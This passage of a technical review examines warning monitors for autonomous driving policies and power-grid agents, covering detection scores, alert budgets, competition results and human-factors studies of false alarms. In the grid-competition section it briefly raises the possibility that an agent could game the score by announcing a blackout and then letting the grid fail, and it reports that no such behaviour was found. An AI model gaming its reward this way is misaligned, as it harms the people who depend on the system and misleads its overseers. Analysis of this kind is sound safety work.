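| ThirdEye | 19 | 66 | 47 | 84 | 69 | 62 |

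According to the abstract, ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, even with relatively few networks. With five networks, this is true for the faulty-network drives and for predictions up to two seconds ahead in mild weather. In extreme weather, however, only 42% of the five-network ensemble's warnings were correct. Its $F_3$ score is still 87% because it missed no failures. SelfOracle did better than this ensemble in extreme weather but much worse on the faulty networks, presumably because sunny images look familiar however badly the car is driving.

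These scores are probably optimistic for every method, because Grewal and colleagues chose the best settings using the same failures they scored the methods on. They tried 63 versions of dropout and 30 ensembles, then gave each selected version the confidence level that suited it best. Ensembles outscored dropout by enough that they would probably still do so in a fairer test. An ensemble of five networks was also faster, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image compared with 13.6 for dropout with 32 passes.

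It is less clear what the ensembles detected. Grewal and colleagues first say they counted false alarms on normal, sunny drives, but later attribute the low precision to measuring it in abnormal conditions. If they used only sunny drives, a monitor that warned continuously through every snowy lap and never in the sun could get a perfect score, because it would catch every failure at every lead time with no false alarms counted against it. Similar behavior might explain why the ensembles caught every failure in extreme weather, even three seconds ahead, but missed many in mild weather. Such a warning would add little during the drive, because a driver can already see that it is dark and snowing.

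The drives came from earlier studies but the ensembles were newly trained, so the ensembles appear to have scored images from cars that other networks were steering. On the faulty-network drives, the ensemble members' predictions may have diverged because a drifting car's camera records the road from unusual angles. This makes ensembles useful for detecting a car in trouble, but the setup does not test whether a faulty network's own uncertainty rises before it fails.

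### Comparing monitors at equal human driving time

Hecker and colleagues avoided choosing a threshold by fixing the share of time the human drives. If that share is 25%, the system hands over the quarter of scenes with the highest scores, and the researchers count the policy's failures in the rest. Handing over at regular intervals would remove about a quarter of the failures, so a useful score has to remove more. This comparison is fairer than one at arbitrary thresholds because the human drives for the same amount of time under every method.

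Their recordings contain about 150,000 short sequences. The trained predictor beat regular handovers as well as dropout uncertainty. They show the comparison with dropout only as a graph, but for regular handovers they also list the gain in safety, without giving a formula for it. With the human driving 40% of the time, the largest gain was 350%. This can't refer to the share of failures removed, because 40% plus another 350% of that would be 180% of all failures. If it instead compares the failures that remain, the gains translate as follows:

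| Human driving time | Failures left, regular handovers | Failures left, predictor, strict tolerance | Failures left, predictor, loose tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 84% | 59% |
| 25% | 75% | 63% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 44% | 13% |

The strict tolerance is 5 degrees or 2 km/h, and the loose one is 10 degrees or 5 km/h. Hecker and colleagues suspect that small irregularities in human driving make failures under the strict tolerance harder to predict. The failures may also be too common. If the policy failed in half of all scenes, handing over a quarter of the scenes could remove at most half of the failures, even with a perfect predictor.

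However, the same amount of human driving can be more or less disruptive depending on how it is divided. The system evaluates four scenes a second, so 15 minutes of human driving could be one continuous stretch or 3,600 separate quarter-seconds, and both count the same in the measure.

The policy also never steered the car. The recordings follow the human's path, so the policy's errors never carried the car into unfamiliar positions. The simulated handover is also instant and perfect, because the human's recorded action counts as correct.

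### Uncertainty in a planner that rates many paths

Newer driving policies often rate many possible paths instead of predicting one steering angle. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) tests warnings for a planner that rates 8,192 paths for the next four seconds. Its uncertainty measure, Cluster Entropy, sorts 100 of these paths into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right. It adds up the ratings in each direction, scales the totals to sum to 1 and takes their entropy, using natural logarithms. Grouping the paths keeps many nearly identical ones from counting as disagreement. The maximum is $\ln 5 = 1.61$, and the paper sets the warning threshold at half of that, 0.8. An even split between two directions gives 0.69, so an ordinary fork would not trigger a warning, but an even split among three gives 1.10 and would.

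On 12,146 frames from recorded real drives, the measure identified 62.8% of the planner's failures. Failures made up 15.6% of frames, so never warning would have been 84.4% accurate, compared with 73.6% for the measure. Accuracy is a poor guide here, though, because it gives a missed failure the same weight as a false alarm. Together, these figures imply that the measure flagged about 24% of the safe frames and that only about a third of its warnings were correct. Three other uncertainty measures did worse, though two of them only slightly.

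Sima and colleagues define failure in this test as a driving score of 0 on a scale up to 100, but their results cast doubt on that definition. If 15.6% of frames scored 0, the average could not exceed 84.4, yet they report an average of 90.3 for the same planner. Some of the frames they counted as failures must therefore have scored above 0.

Sima and colleagues also tested an automatic response to the warnings, which replaced the planned path with the most similar of 20 generally safe paths. The share of frames without an at-fault collision rose from 98.4% to 99.7%, but the average driving score fell from 90.3 to 64.2. The car made almost no progress, and that part of the score fell from 86.5 to 8.2. They conclude that such fallbacks are too conservative.

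The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is inconsistent with the test of the warnings. At the same threshold, the measure flagged about 30% of frames. Even if the car had made no progress in any of those, the rest would have kept the average above 55. Either the fallback replaced paths in far more frames than the measure flagged, or the averages leave out the frames it did not change. Sima and colleagues raised the score to 92.6 by instead using the entropy to adjust the planner's weights during the drive. As in Hecker and colleagues' test, the planner did not control the car, so neither result shows how a whole drive would have gone.

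### Reading failure from a policy's internal features

CARLA, a more detailed simulator with city traffic, lets the policy control the car. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a monitor for three recent driving policies. The monitor takes each policy's internal features for other road users, the car itself and the map, and gives every item a risk score. It then combines the scores, emphasising the highest, so that averaging over many harmless objects does not hide one dangerous pedestrian. Like Hecker and colleagues' predictor, it learns from recorded failures, which here include collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and leaving the route.

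The table compares it with two monitors that need no recorded failures. One measures how much recent plans and controls change, and the other compares the planned path's cost under different traffic predictions. At its threshold, each monitor flags at most 5% of the images that are not followed by a failure within two seconds.

| Policy and monitor | AUROC per image | Share of failures with a warning in the last 2 s |
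|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer, changing plans | 0.72 | 51% |
| DriveTransformer, planning cost | 0.50 | 32% |
| DriveTransformer, trained monitor | 0.83 | 50% |
| UniAD, changing plans | 0.75 | 57% |
| UniAD, planning cost | 0.52 | 49% |
| UniAD, trained monitor | 0.87 | 73% |

The planning-cost monitor ranked images hardly better than chance, but it seemed to catch between a third and a half of the failures. At 20 images a second, the two-second window contains 40 images, and a high score on any one of them counts as a hit. A useless monitor that flagged 5% of images independently would get a hit before $1 - 0.95^{40} = 87\%$ of failures. Real scores come in bursts, so chance produces fewer hits than this, but an engineer still needs to compare every hit rate with that of an uninformative score that clusters in the same way. By this standard, the trained monitor is useful, but less so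 than its hit rates suggest.

Its warnings also come late. For the failures it caught, the first warning in the window came on average 1.4 to 1.7 seconds before the failure across the three policies. Flagging 5% of safe images would keep the warning on for three minutes of every hour of safe driving, much better than 17 minutes but still too much for most drivers.

Liang and colleagues chose these thresholds using the test drives themselves. In a stricter check, they fixed the thresholds before testing on new routes. On 220 routes from the same benchmark, the monitor caught 69–72% of failures and flagged 2.7–6.4% of safe images. On 20 routes from another benchmark, it caught 50–68% of failures. This is good evidence that the monitor did not just memorise particular junctions, although all the routes were in the same simulator.

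### Takeovers on real roads

Results from real roads are much less encouraging. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 205 hours of everyday driving from 173 people whose cars could steer or control their own speed under supervision. They trained models to predict whether the driver would take back control within the next three seconds, using data such as road and cabin video, the car's movements and the driver's use of the controls. When limited to one false alarm per hour, the best model predicted 28% of takeovers.

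Even this modest figure depended mostly on signs that the driver had begun to act. When Wang and colleagues hid the pedals and steering inputs from the models and required each prediction to come at least a second before the driver acted, the models caught at most 2%. Longer recordings and larger models did not help much. Predicting a takeover from the driver's foot on the brake may help smooth the transfer of control, but it comes too late to warn that driver.

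These models predict takeovers from outside the driving policy, so their failure is weak evidence about ensembles or other measures of a policy's own uncertainty. The closest test of a policy's own output involves openpilot, a driver-assistance system whose network predicts the probability that the driver will disengage it. Wang and colleagues recovered these predictions for only five test routes. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.29, compared with 0.12 for guessing and 0.77 for a model that also had the driver's inputs. The openpilot network therefore did better than guessing, but five routes are too few to estimate how much better it is in general.

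Takeovers are also a poor proxy for policy failures. The benchmark contains 1,793 takeovers in 162 hours, or about 11 an hour, and drivers started 92.5% of them. Many probably took over for ordinary reasons, such as leaving a motorway. A monitor that gave no warning before these takeovers would be marked as missing them, even though the policy was driving well. *DRARL* (2025) tries to automatically separate casual takeovers from policy failures, and correctly recognised 2,221 of 2,400 frames from casual takeovers.

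Another option is to test only on takeovers that were clearly necessary. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) provides a public dataset of safety-critical takeovers, with front-camera video and vehicle signals. Clips centred on takeovers could show whether a warning would have come in time, but counting false alarms per hour also requires long stretches of uneventful driving.

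### From the simulator to the road

A policy can crash as many times as needed in simulated tests. Tests on recorded drives use real images but include no crashes caused by the policy. Neither kind of test shows how well a policy's uncertainty predicts its own failures on a real road.

Some simplifications in simulators probably make warnings look better than they would on real roads. Grewal and colleagues' car drove at a constant speed on closed tracks, and the weather was bad for the whole lap. On a real road, fog may thicken over several minutes, or a patch of ice may appear only a second before the car reaches it. The simulated drives also averaged more than three failures each, which raises precision far above what it would be on real roads.

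Other simplifications could affect the results in either direction. Real snow, for example, may disrupt a network more or less than rendered snow. No one responded to the warnings in these tests, so a hit means only that a warning came before the failure, not that a person could have prevented it. Liang and colleagues therefore want tests on real roads to include what happens after an alert.

A developer could start by recording the scores in cars with a safety driver, without issuing warnings. The developer would have to fix the warning threshold in advance and have people who can't see the scores judge which takeovers prevented a failure. A few hundred hours would be enough to tell one false alarm an hour from ten. Measuring the detection rate would take far longer. If the policy failed once every 500 hours, collecting 100 failures would take 50,000 hours, and a measured detection rate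 of 70% would still have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

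## Rationing warnings when the operator's attention is limited

The cost rule for thresholds assumes that every warning burdens the operator equally, but an operator who has just dealt with three warnings has less attention left for a fourth. An engineer can account for this by giving the system a limited budget of warnings, so that it has to save them for the moments that matter most. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a public competition that tested this idea. Each entry was a program that ran a simulated electricity grid and had to send a warning when it had low confidence in its own actions.

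The competition is part of a series that RTE, the French grid operator, launched in 2019 (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The winners of earlier rounds kept the grid running in more and more test scenarios. But Marot argues in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* (2022) that they were still far from perfect, so operators would not trust them to run a grid alone. RTE therefore wanted an assistant that alerts operators when it may fail.

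### A grid under attack

The test covered 24 simulated weeks, each with 2,016 steps of five minutes. At every step, the program, or agent, receives the state of the whole grid and can reroute power cheaply by switching lines or rearranging the connections in a substation. There are more than 70,000 such actions. It can also pay power stations to change their output. A line that stays overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnects automatically, and its current shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. If any substation can no longer meet its demand, the run ends and counts as a blackout.

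A simulated opponent also disconnects one of ten lines about once a day, at a random time, for two to eight hours. The agent can simulate the immediate effect of an action, but it cannot know when the next attack will come or exactly how much electricity people will use. Some blackouts follow an attack so quickly that the agent could warn the operator in time only if it did so before the attack.

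### The budget and the score

The operator's attention is a number $\alpha$ that changes at each step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha_t - 1 & \text{if the agent sends a warning,} \\ \min(3,\ \alpha_t + 1.5/288) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A day has 288 steps, so a silent agent regains 1.5 units a day, to a maximum of 3. It needs at least one unit to send a warning. Starting with a full budget, an agent can send three warnings in quick succession but must then wait 16 hours for a fourth. It can send at most 13 in a week.

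The agent earns 100 points for warnings if a week passes without a blackout, however many warnings it sent. It loses 200 points if a blackout happens without a valid warning. A valid warning comes between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. Marot and colleagues chose 35 minutes as the ideal, because the operator needs time to study the problem, but a warning more than an hour ahead is not specific enough. The agent also has to name one of three regions of the grid, and it loses a third of the points if it names the wrong one. If several warnings are valid, only the best one counts. The warning score makes up 30% of the final result, and a score for operating costs makes up the rest.

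For a valid warning sent $L$ minutes ahead, the paper gives the formula

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{|L - 35|}{25}\right) F,$$

where $F$ is 1 for the right region and 0.67 for the wrong one. A warning 40 minutes ahead that names the wrong region should therefore earn $100 \times (1 - 0.2) \times 0.67 = 54$ points. But the paper's own results table lists 64 for a warning 40 minutes ahead. Squaring the time penalty gives this number:

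$$100 \times (1 - 0.2^2) \times 0.67 = 64 .$$

The squared version reproduces the scores of all nine valid warnings in the table, while the printed formula fits only the two sent exactly 35 minutes ahead. Marot and colleagues' journal version (2022) has the same formula and the same table. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, part of the grid simulator, also uses a "square function" for the time penalty in a reward for training agents. The printed formula is therefore probably wrong, although the simulator code doesn't prove it, because the competition calculated its scores with a separate part of the code. The difference affects how an entrant should design an agent, since a warning 20 minutes ahead with the right region earns 64 points under the squared penalty and only 40 under the linear one.

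A false warning has no direct penalty in this score. It only uses up budget, which may leave the agent unable to announce a later blackout. Suppose spending one unit of budget lowers the expected later score by $D$ points if no blackout follows, and a valid warning gains $G$ points if a blackout does follow. Under the cost rule, the agent should send a warning when the probability of a blackout at the right lead time exceeds $D/(D+G)$.

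A warning at the ideal time that names the wrong region earns 67 points instead of −200, so $G$ is 267. If $D$ is 3 points with a full budget and 60 points for the last unit, the threshold rises from 1% to 18%. An agent with a fixed threshold would warn too rarely with a full budget or too often with a nearly empty one.

The score also gives an agent that expects trouble a reason to send a warning and then let the grid fail at the predicted time, because a perfectly announced blackout earns the same 100 points as no blackout. The operating score discourages this, and Marot and colleagues found no sign of it in the failed runs of the two best agents.

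### What the best agents announced

The competition attracted 100 participants. The winner, xd_silly, had a warning score of 52, and the runner-up, SupremaciaChina, had 31. Both agents avoided a blackout in 16 of the 24 weeks. An agent with that record that never sent a warning would have scored zero ($16 \times 100 - 8 \times 200$), so warnings raised both agents' scores substantially.

The table shows the nine weeks in which at least one agent failed, with the lead time and score of each agent's best warning.

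| Week | xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| December, first | 10 min, −200 | 10 min, −200 |
| December, second | 45 min, 56 | 40 min, 64 |
| January, first | 20 min, 43 | 75 min, −200 |
| January, second | 35 min, 67 | 45 min, 56 |
| February | 10 min, −200 | 15 min, 24 |
| March | no blackout | 10 min, −200 |
| June | 35 min, 100 | no blackout |
| November, first | 40 min, 64 | 10 min, −200 |
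| November, second | 10 min, −200 | 20 min, 43 |

The winner gave a valid warning in five of its eight failed weeks and the runner-up in four of eight. With so few failures, the winner's true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. The table also does not quite match the leaderboard. Adding 100 points for each successful week gives averages of 55 and 41 instead of 52 and 31, and Marot and colleagues do not explain the difference.

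The agent sent a warning in all seven misses. In six of them, the warning came ten minutes before the blackout, just too late to count. This often happened right after an attack on a high-voltage line. In the February week, both agents sent their best warning at the same step, but the winner's grid failed ten minutes later and the runner-up's lasted fifteen. Those five minutes made a difference of 224 points. The warning score therefore depends partly on how long an agent can keep a failing grid running.

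The agents were poor at locating the problem. Only one of the nine valid warnings earned full credit for identifying the region, whereas guessing among three regions would be right about three times. Some of the other eight may have named the right region along with a wrong one, since RTE's training reward gives no credit for the region if a warning names more than one. Either way, an operator could not have relied on the warnings to know where to look.

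In the first January week, the runner-up sent its last warning 75 minutes before the blackout, ran out of budget, and then made a long series of changes to the grid without being able to send another. The winner survived the same evening with four actions. Its own blackout came 95 minutes before the end of the week, and it still had enough budget to send a warning 20 minutes beforehand. Overall, the winner had less than one unit of budget left 1.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the runner-up.

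In other weeks, an empty budget made the agents' timing look better than it was. Both agents sent their last warning 35 to 45 minutes before two of the blackouts, which was close to the ideal. Marot and colleagues suspect that the agents would have sent another warning if they had had the budget, and that they "luckily" ran out at the right time.

### How many warnings were false

The paper does not count false warnings, but they can be estimated. The winner ran for about 132 days, over 16 complete weeks and eight shorter runs, and averaged 0.63 warnings a day, or about 83 in total. If only one warning was valid for each of the five announced blackouts, about 6% of its warnings were correct by the competition's definition. The runner-up averaged 0.78 warnings a day over 136 days, or about 106 in total, of which 4% were correct under the same assumption.

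Some of the other warnings may still have been useful. Three of the winner's warnings came ten minutes before blackouts. Others probably came when the grid was overloaded and the agent had found no way to relieve it, but the grid recovered anyway. An operator might well have wanted to check the grid then, or could have found a cheaper or safer solution. The competition's scoring doesn't measure how often such warnings would have been useful, because it depends only on whether a blackout follows.

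The winner also sent few warnings, about one every 38 hours. If an operator spent 35 minutes on each, the warnings would take an average of 22 minutes a day.

The winner announced 63% of its blackouts, much better than random warnings would have done. Warnings sent at random times, at the winner's rate, would be valid for blackouts during only 2% of the day. A fairer comparison is an agent that sends one warning at a random moment during each attack. If attacks lasted four hours, that agent would announce about 21% of the blackouts that came more than an hour into an attack. The comparison is rough because the winner had only eight failures.

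### Warnings from rules and simulation

The leading agents based their warnings largely on rules and simulation rather than on the spread of an action distribution. The winner uses a neural network to predict how its actions will affect the load on each line, searches through sequences of up to four actions, and simulates the most promising ones. If a line is overloaded and no sequence relieves it, the agent sends a warning, unless it has sent one within the last three steps. The search does not explicitly account for uncertainty about what will happen during a sequence.

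The runner-up uses rules that check for overloads and disconnected lines and leave at least five steps between warnings. It also has a learned model that estimates how appropriate a warning would be, and it can send one if the estimate exceeds 70%. Adding this model to the rules improved the warning score by a few points on validation runs. The competition is therefore good evidence that a budget can reward selective warnings, but we can learn little from it about how well ensembles or entropy would work under a budget.

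Marot and colleagues then tested two simple sets of rules for sending warnings on two other agents. The first set sends a warning if a line is disconnected and another is overloaded. The second also simulates the loss of each line that the opponent can attack, and sends a warning if this would cause a severe overload and the agent has not sent one recently. One agent never acts on the grid, while the other uses simulation to look for corrective actions. Both agents failed in all 24 test runs.

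| Agent | Failures announced, first rules | Failures announced, with simulated line losses |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Active | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

Rules that measure danger on the grid predict the passive agent's failures well because it never fixes anything. When one line is out and another is overloaded, a blackout is nearly inevitable. The active agent can repair some of these situations, so the same rules produce unnecessary warnings and use up its warning budget. The situations it can't repair also tend to be more complicated, so simple signs of trouble are less likely to reveal them. To predict the active agent's failures, a rule would also need to estimate whether the agent can resolve the danger.

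Better agents do not necessarily announce a smaller share of their failures. The competition winner was far more capable than the active agent, avoiding a blackout in 16 of 24 weeks, yet it announced a slightly higher share of its failures (63% compared with 54%). This may be because its warnings depend on whether its own search has found a solution, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

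### An operator made of three numbers

No human operator took part in the competition. It represents the operator only by how much of the attention budget each warning uses, how quickly the budget recovers, and how large it can get. Marot and colleagues do not derive these values from measurements of people. Naming a region in a warning had no effect on the simulated grid, because nobody was there to use the information.

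The budget is also simpler than their account of trust. They argue that a relevant warning should strengthen the relationship between operator and agent, an irrelevant one should weaken it, and an unannounced failure should damage it badly. In the competition, however, every warning uses one unit of the budget, whether or not it is relevant. A budget closer to their account could restore part of that unit when the operator marks a warning as useful. The operator's marks would also give the agent feedback on warnings that no blackout followed.

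A real operator's available attention also depends on what else is happening. In a storm, several lines may fail within an hour, and the operator may already be busy when the agent sends its first warning. The fixed budget would still allow three warnings in quick succession, even though the operator might have time for only the most urgent. On a quiet night, it could block a fourth warning that the operator would have had time to check.

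### From a budget to a price per alert

In the 2023 edition of the competition, agents instead had to report whether they could cope if a particular line failed within the next hour, according to *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, the company that won. This is a fairer test of how well an agent can estimate its own limits, because the agent doesn't have to predict when a random attack will come. It can simulate the loss of the line and check whether it finds a solution.

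RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* contains the default rewards for training such agents. Each attack earns one of four rewards:

| | Grid survives the next hour | Blackout within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alert before the attack | −1 | +2 |
| No alert | +1 | −10 |

A needless alert scores 2 points less than staying silent, and failing to send a needed alert scores 12 points less than sending it. By the cost rule, the agent should send an alert when its estimated probability that an attack on the line would lead to a blackout is above $2/(2+12)$, or about 14%.

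This reward has no attention budget. It also scores an alert only if an attack follows, so an agent loses nothing by keeping an alert on all week for a line that the opponent never attacks. This would be reasonable if the alerts were a list of weak points that the operator could consult at any time. But if each alert interrupts the operator, the system would still need to limit how many it sends.

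Artelys won in 2023 because of its alerts, finishing with 64.96 points to the runner-up's 64.11. The runner-up scored higher on operating costs (61.93 compared with 61.52) and use of renewable energy (98.1 compared with 85.1), but Artelys scored 61.13 for its alerts and the runner-up only 48.97. Alerts count for a quarter of the total in the scoring code by RTE (2023), so this gap was worth about 3 points. Artelys attributes its score to foreseeing its agent's failures better. It gives no count of alerts or announced blackouts, so it is unclear whether its agent was more selective than the 2021 winner's.

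### Assistants for control rooms

When attention is limited, a system can also give the operator a proposed solution along with the problem. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype assistant that does this, built from the agent that won the 2022 competition. It suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines, and the operator decides whether to act on the suggestions.

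They also tested how well the agent's plans would work if the forecast were wrong. They made plans for the original forecast, then simulated them with 10% more or less wind power, or with 25% more in one half of the grid and 25% less in the other. Over 75% of the actions that changed the grid's connections still reduced congestion. A small share did much worse than doing nothing and could have caused disastrous overloads.

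A test like this could help ration warnings if the assistant simulated each proposed action under several possible forecasts and asked the operator to look closely only at actions that sometimes make matters much worse. The test measures an action's consequences, which the entropy of an action distribution does not. Fuxjäger and colleagues were considering a more elaborate version for their assistant.

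AI4REALNET, a European research project that began in October 2023, is bringing this work closer to operators. Its partners include RTE, the grid operator TenneT, and railway and air traffic organisations (ZHAW, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation (AI4REALNET)*). The project has six use cases across three kinds of infrastructure, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. Its grid assistant, AINETUS, combines an operator interface with RTE's simulator, several learned agents and an alarm function, according to slides by AI4REALNET (2026). Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the software is now freely available, so other grid operators can try it. Including an alarm function in a released assistant goes further than testing one in a competition, but it doesn't by itself show that operators make better decisions with the alarm.

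In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), expert instructors assess AI agents in a simulator, using a curriculum that regulators have certified for human trainees. The instructors assess how well the agents control traffic, not how well the agents warn people. A similar exercise with grid operators could measure how long each warning takes to handle and how many an operator can handle before the quality of the checks declines. Engineers could then use measured values instead of the competition's assumptions about how much attention each warning uses, how fast attention recovers and how much an operator has at most.

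## How operators respond to warnings

The grid competition represented its operator by three numbers, but experiments with people show that their response to a warning depends on how earlier warnings turned out. The experiments also show that a poor warning system can leave people worse off than having none. Researchers usually use Meyer's (2001) distinction between compliance, which means acting when a warning comes, and reliance, which means getting on with other work when there is no warning. For example, an operator complies by checking a robot's grip after a warning, and relies on the system by packing boxes between warnings.

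### What a warning and a silence should mean

Compliance should depend on the precision of the warnings. Reliance should depend on how often a failure happens without a warning. False alarms and misses affect these two numbers very differently. Suppose again that a robot fails in 10 of 1,000 runs:

| Monitor | Chance of failure after a warning | Chance of failure without a warning |
|---|---|---|
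| Detects 90% of failures, 5% false alarms | 15% | 0.11% |
| Twice as many false alarms | 8% | 0.11% |
| Twice as many misses | 14% | 0.21% |

Doubling the false alarms nearly halves the probability that a warning is correct but barely changes the probability of a failure when there is no warning. A rational operator would therefore respond to more false alarms by complying less with warnings. If the misses double instead, failures without a warning become twice as likely, while warnings remain about as accurate as before, so the operator would respond by relying less on the absence of a warning.

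When compliance falls, operators respond slowly to warnings or ignore them, which is often called the cry-wolf effect. Reduced reliance is harder to notice because operators still catch the failures, but they neglect other work to watch for them. Too much reliance is also dangerous. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) discuss operators who fail to react because they depend too heavily on computer support.

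People also tend to respond to warnings in proportion to their precision (the share that are correct), which is a poor strategy. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had participants run a simulated chemical plant with alarms they could not check. When half of the alarms were correct, only 8% of participants responded to nearly all of them, compared with 90% when nine in ten were correct. At medium precision, most of the others responded to roughly the share of alarms that was correct. Below a precision of 40%, many more participants ignored nearly every alarm.

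For the robot that carries glasses, checking all 59 of its monitor's warnings costs $59 and saves $180 worth of glasses. An operator who checks only 15% of warnings, because only 15% are correct, spends about $9 and saves about $27. This reduces the same monitor's net benefit from $121 to $18.

In a further experiment, Manzey and colleagues let participants check whether an alarm was correct. Participants then ignored far fewer alarms, even when checking took more effort, but they began to ignore alarms again when the researchers made their other task more demanding. An easy way to check warnings therefore helps most when operators have time to use it.

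### False alarms that damage both responses

If false alarms affected only compliance, operators with a false-alarm-prone aid would still relax when it was silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students at the University of Illinois in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007). Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a button when the gauge's value left a safe range that changed every 30 seconds.

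The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials. One group of students had no aid, and the other three groups had an aid that announced failures aloud. Two of the aids were correct in 60% of trials, one because it gave false alarms and the other because it missed failures. The researchers told the groups using these two aids which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
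|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | none | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False warnings | none | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Failures without a warning | 40 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Tracking error before any failure or warning | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Accuracy at detecting failures ($d'$) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to respond to an announced failure | 0.91 (unannounced) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

$d'$ measures the distance, in standard deviations, between the evidence a person has when there is a failure and when there is none. The table reverses the labels that the report's text gives to the tracking errors of 98 and 131. Those labels are probably swapped, because lower error is better and the text also claims that the perfect aid probably improved tracking.

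The compliance results fit the simple division. Misses did not slow students' responses to correct warnings, but with false alarms students took about four times as long to respond as with a perfect aid. Students in the false-alarm group still agreed with 93% of the correct warnings, so most of the delay probably came from checking the gauge first. They also accepted 35% of the false warnings. Their aid announced every failure, but it made them slower and less accurate than students with no aid.

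The reliance results do not fit, because the false-alarm group's tracking was worse than with the perfect aid even in safe trials where the aid stayed silent throughout. Silence always meant that the gauge was safe for this group, so the students could have concentrated on tracking. Misses also reduced reliance, as expected. The students with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures it missed, but they had to keep reading the gauge themselves.

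Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons why false alarms affected both responses. A false alarm is easy to notice and annoying, so it may damage trust in the aid as a whole, while a miss can go unnoticed until the trial ends. The students may also have looked at the gauge in advance to judge the next warning faster. Or the sound itself may have been disruptive, because the false-alarm group heard 72 warnings in 40 minutes and the miss group heard only eight. Reducing only the number of sounds would help much more under the last explanation than under the first.

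An earlier eye-tracking study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, suggests the same. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues gave pilots of a simulated drone an aid that was 60% reliable. By Dixon and colleagues' account, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes to the gauges and away from their other tasks, though the study was too small for a firm conclusion.

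False alarms may not always be worse than misses. In the student experiment, the difference in tracking between the two faulty aids could have been due to chance. The false-alarm aid also gave a warning in 80% of safe trials, far more than most monitors would. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found nearly the opposite with student pilots who tracked a target while watching for air traffic conflicts. An aid with four false alarms for every miss led to better performance than one with equal numbers of each. Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that participants' behaviour changed more with small changes in misses than with changes in false alarms. The harm from a false alarm probably depends on how long it takes to dismiss, and reading the students' gauge took effort.

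### How reliable an aid must be

Wickens and Dixon (2007) used 35 results from 20 studies to estimate the reliability at which an imperfect aid stops helping. They fitted a line relating the aid's reliability to the benefit or harm compared with working unaided. The line crossed zero at a reliability of about 70%, below which people did worse with the aid than without it. Wickens and Colcombe, who put the threshold nearer 75%, note that people continue to depend on aids below it, even though they could ignore them.

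Reliability explained only 41% of the variation between results, so an aid that is 75% reliable could easily do harm in one job, and one that is 65% reliable could help in another. Wickens and Dixon also found that people with a poor aid tended to maintain their performance on their other task, so the harm appeared mainly in the task the aid was meant to support.

A bigger difficulty is that reliability here means the share of all cases in which the aid is correct. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, both faulty aids were 60% reliable, but one aid's warnings were correct 56% of the time and the other's were always correct. The students responded to them very differently. Reliability also rises automatically when failures are rare. If the robot fails in one run out of 100, a monitor that never warns is 99% reliable. The monitor with 5% false alarms is 95% reliable, far above the threshold,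 yet 85% of its warnings are false.

Laboratory studies make failures frequent so that enough occur in an hour to study. A threshold from those studies therefore does not apply to a policy that rarely fails. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) looked for an acceptable level of accuracy for software that predicts conflicts between aircraft, it observed that the same software can appear very accurate or very inaccurate, depending on the method of analysis. An engineer should therefore report precision and the rate of missed failures separately, at the failure rate expected in use.

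### Yes/no warnings and graded ones

A yes/no warning discards most of the information in an uncertainty score. A score barely over the threshold triggers the same warning as one far above it, so an operator who has learned that most warnings are false may ignore both. A graded warning uses at least two thresholds, for example to show a yellow light for a possible failure and a red light for a probable one.

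Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) used the term "likelihood alarm display" for a warning that shows how likely a signal is. Their participants tracked a target while judging whether four numbers on a display came from a signal or from noise, and a simulated monitor showed them the likelihood of a signal. The graded display could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to the demands on it. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, found that people with graded alarms may respond to fewer alarms overall but are more likely to respond to the true ones. The difference was clearest when their other work was demanding.

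Graded alerts do not always help. Wickens and Colcombe found no advantage for them in their cockpit task. Even a well-designed grade may lead people to treat the lower level as unimportant. An experiment with 60 students at a simulated chemical plant tested this by comparing four alarms built on the same detector. Faults occurred in 30% of cases, and the students could not check whether an alarm was correct.

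| Design | Share of warnings that were correct, by level |
|---|---|
| Yes/no, low threshold | 43% |
| Three states | 29% (yellow), 88% (red) |
| Four states | 18% (yellow), 50% (amber), 88% (red) |
| Yes/no, higher threshold | 69% |

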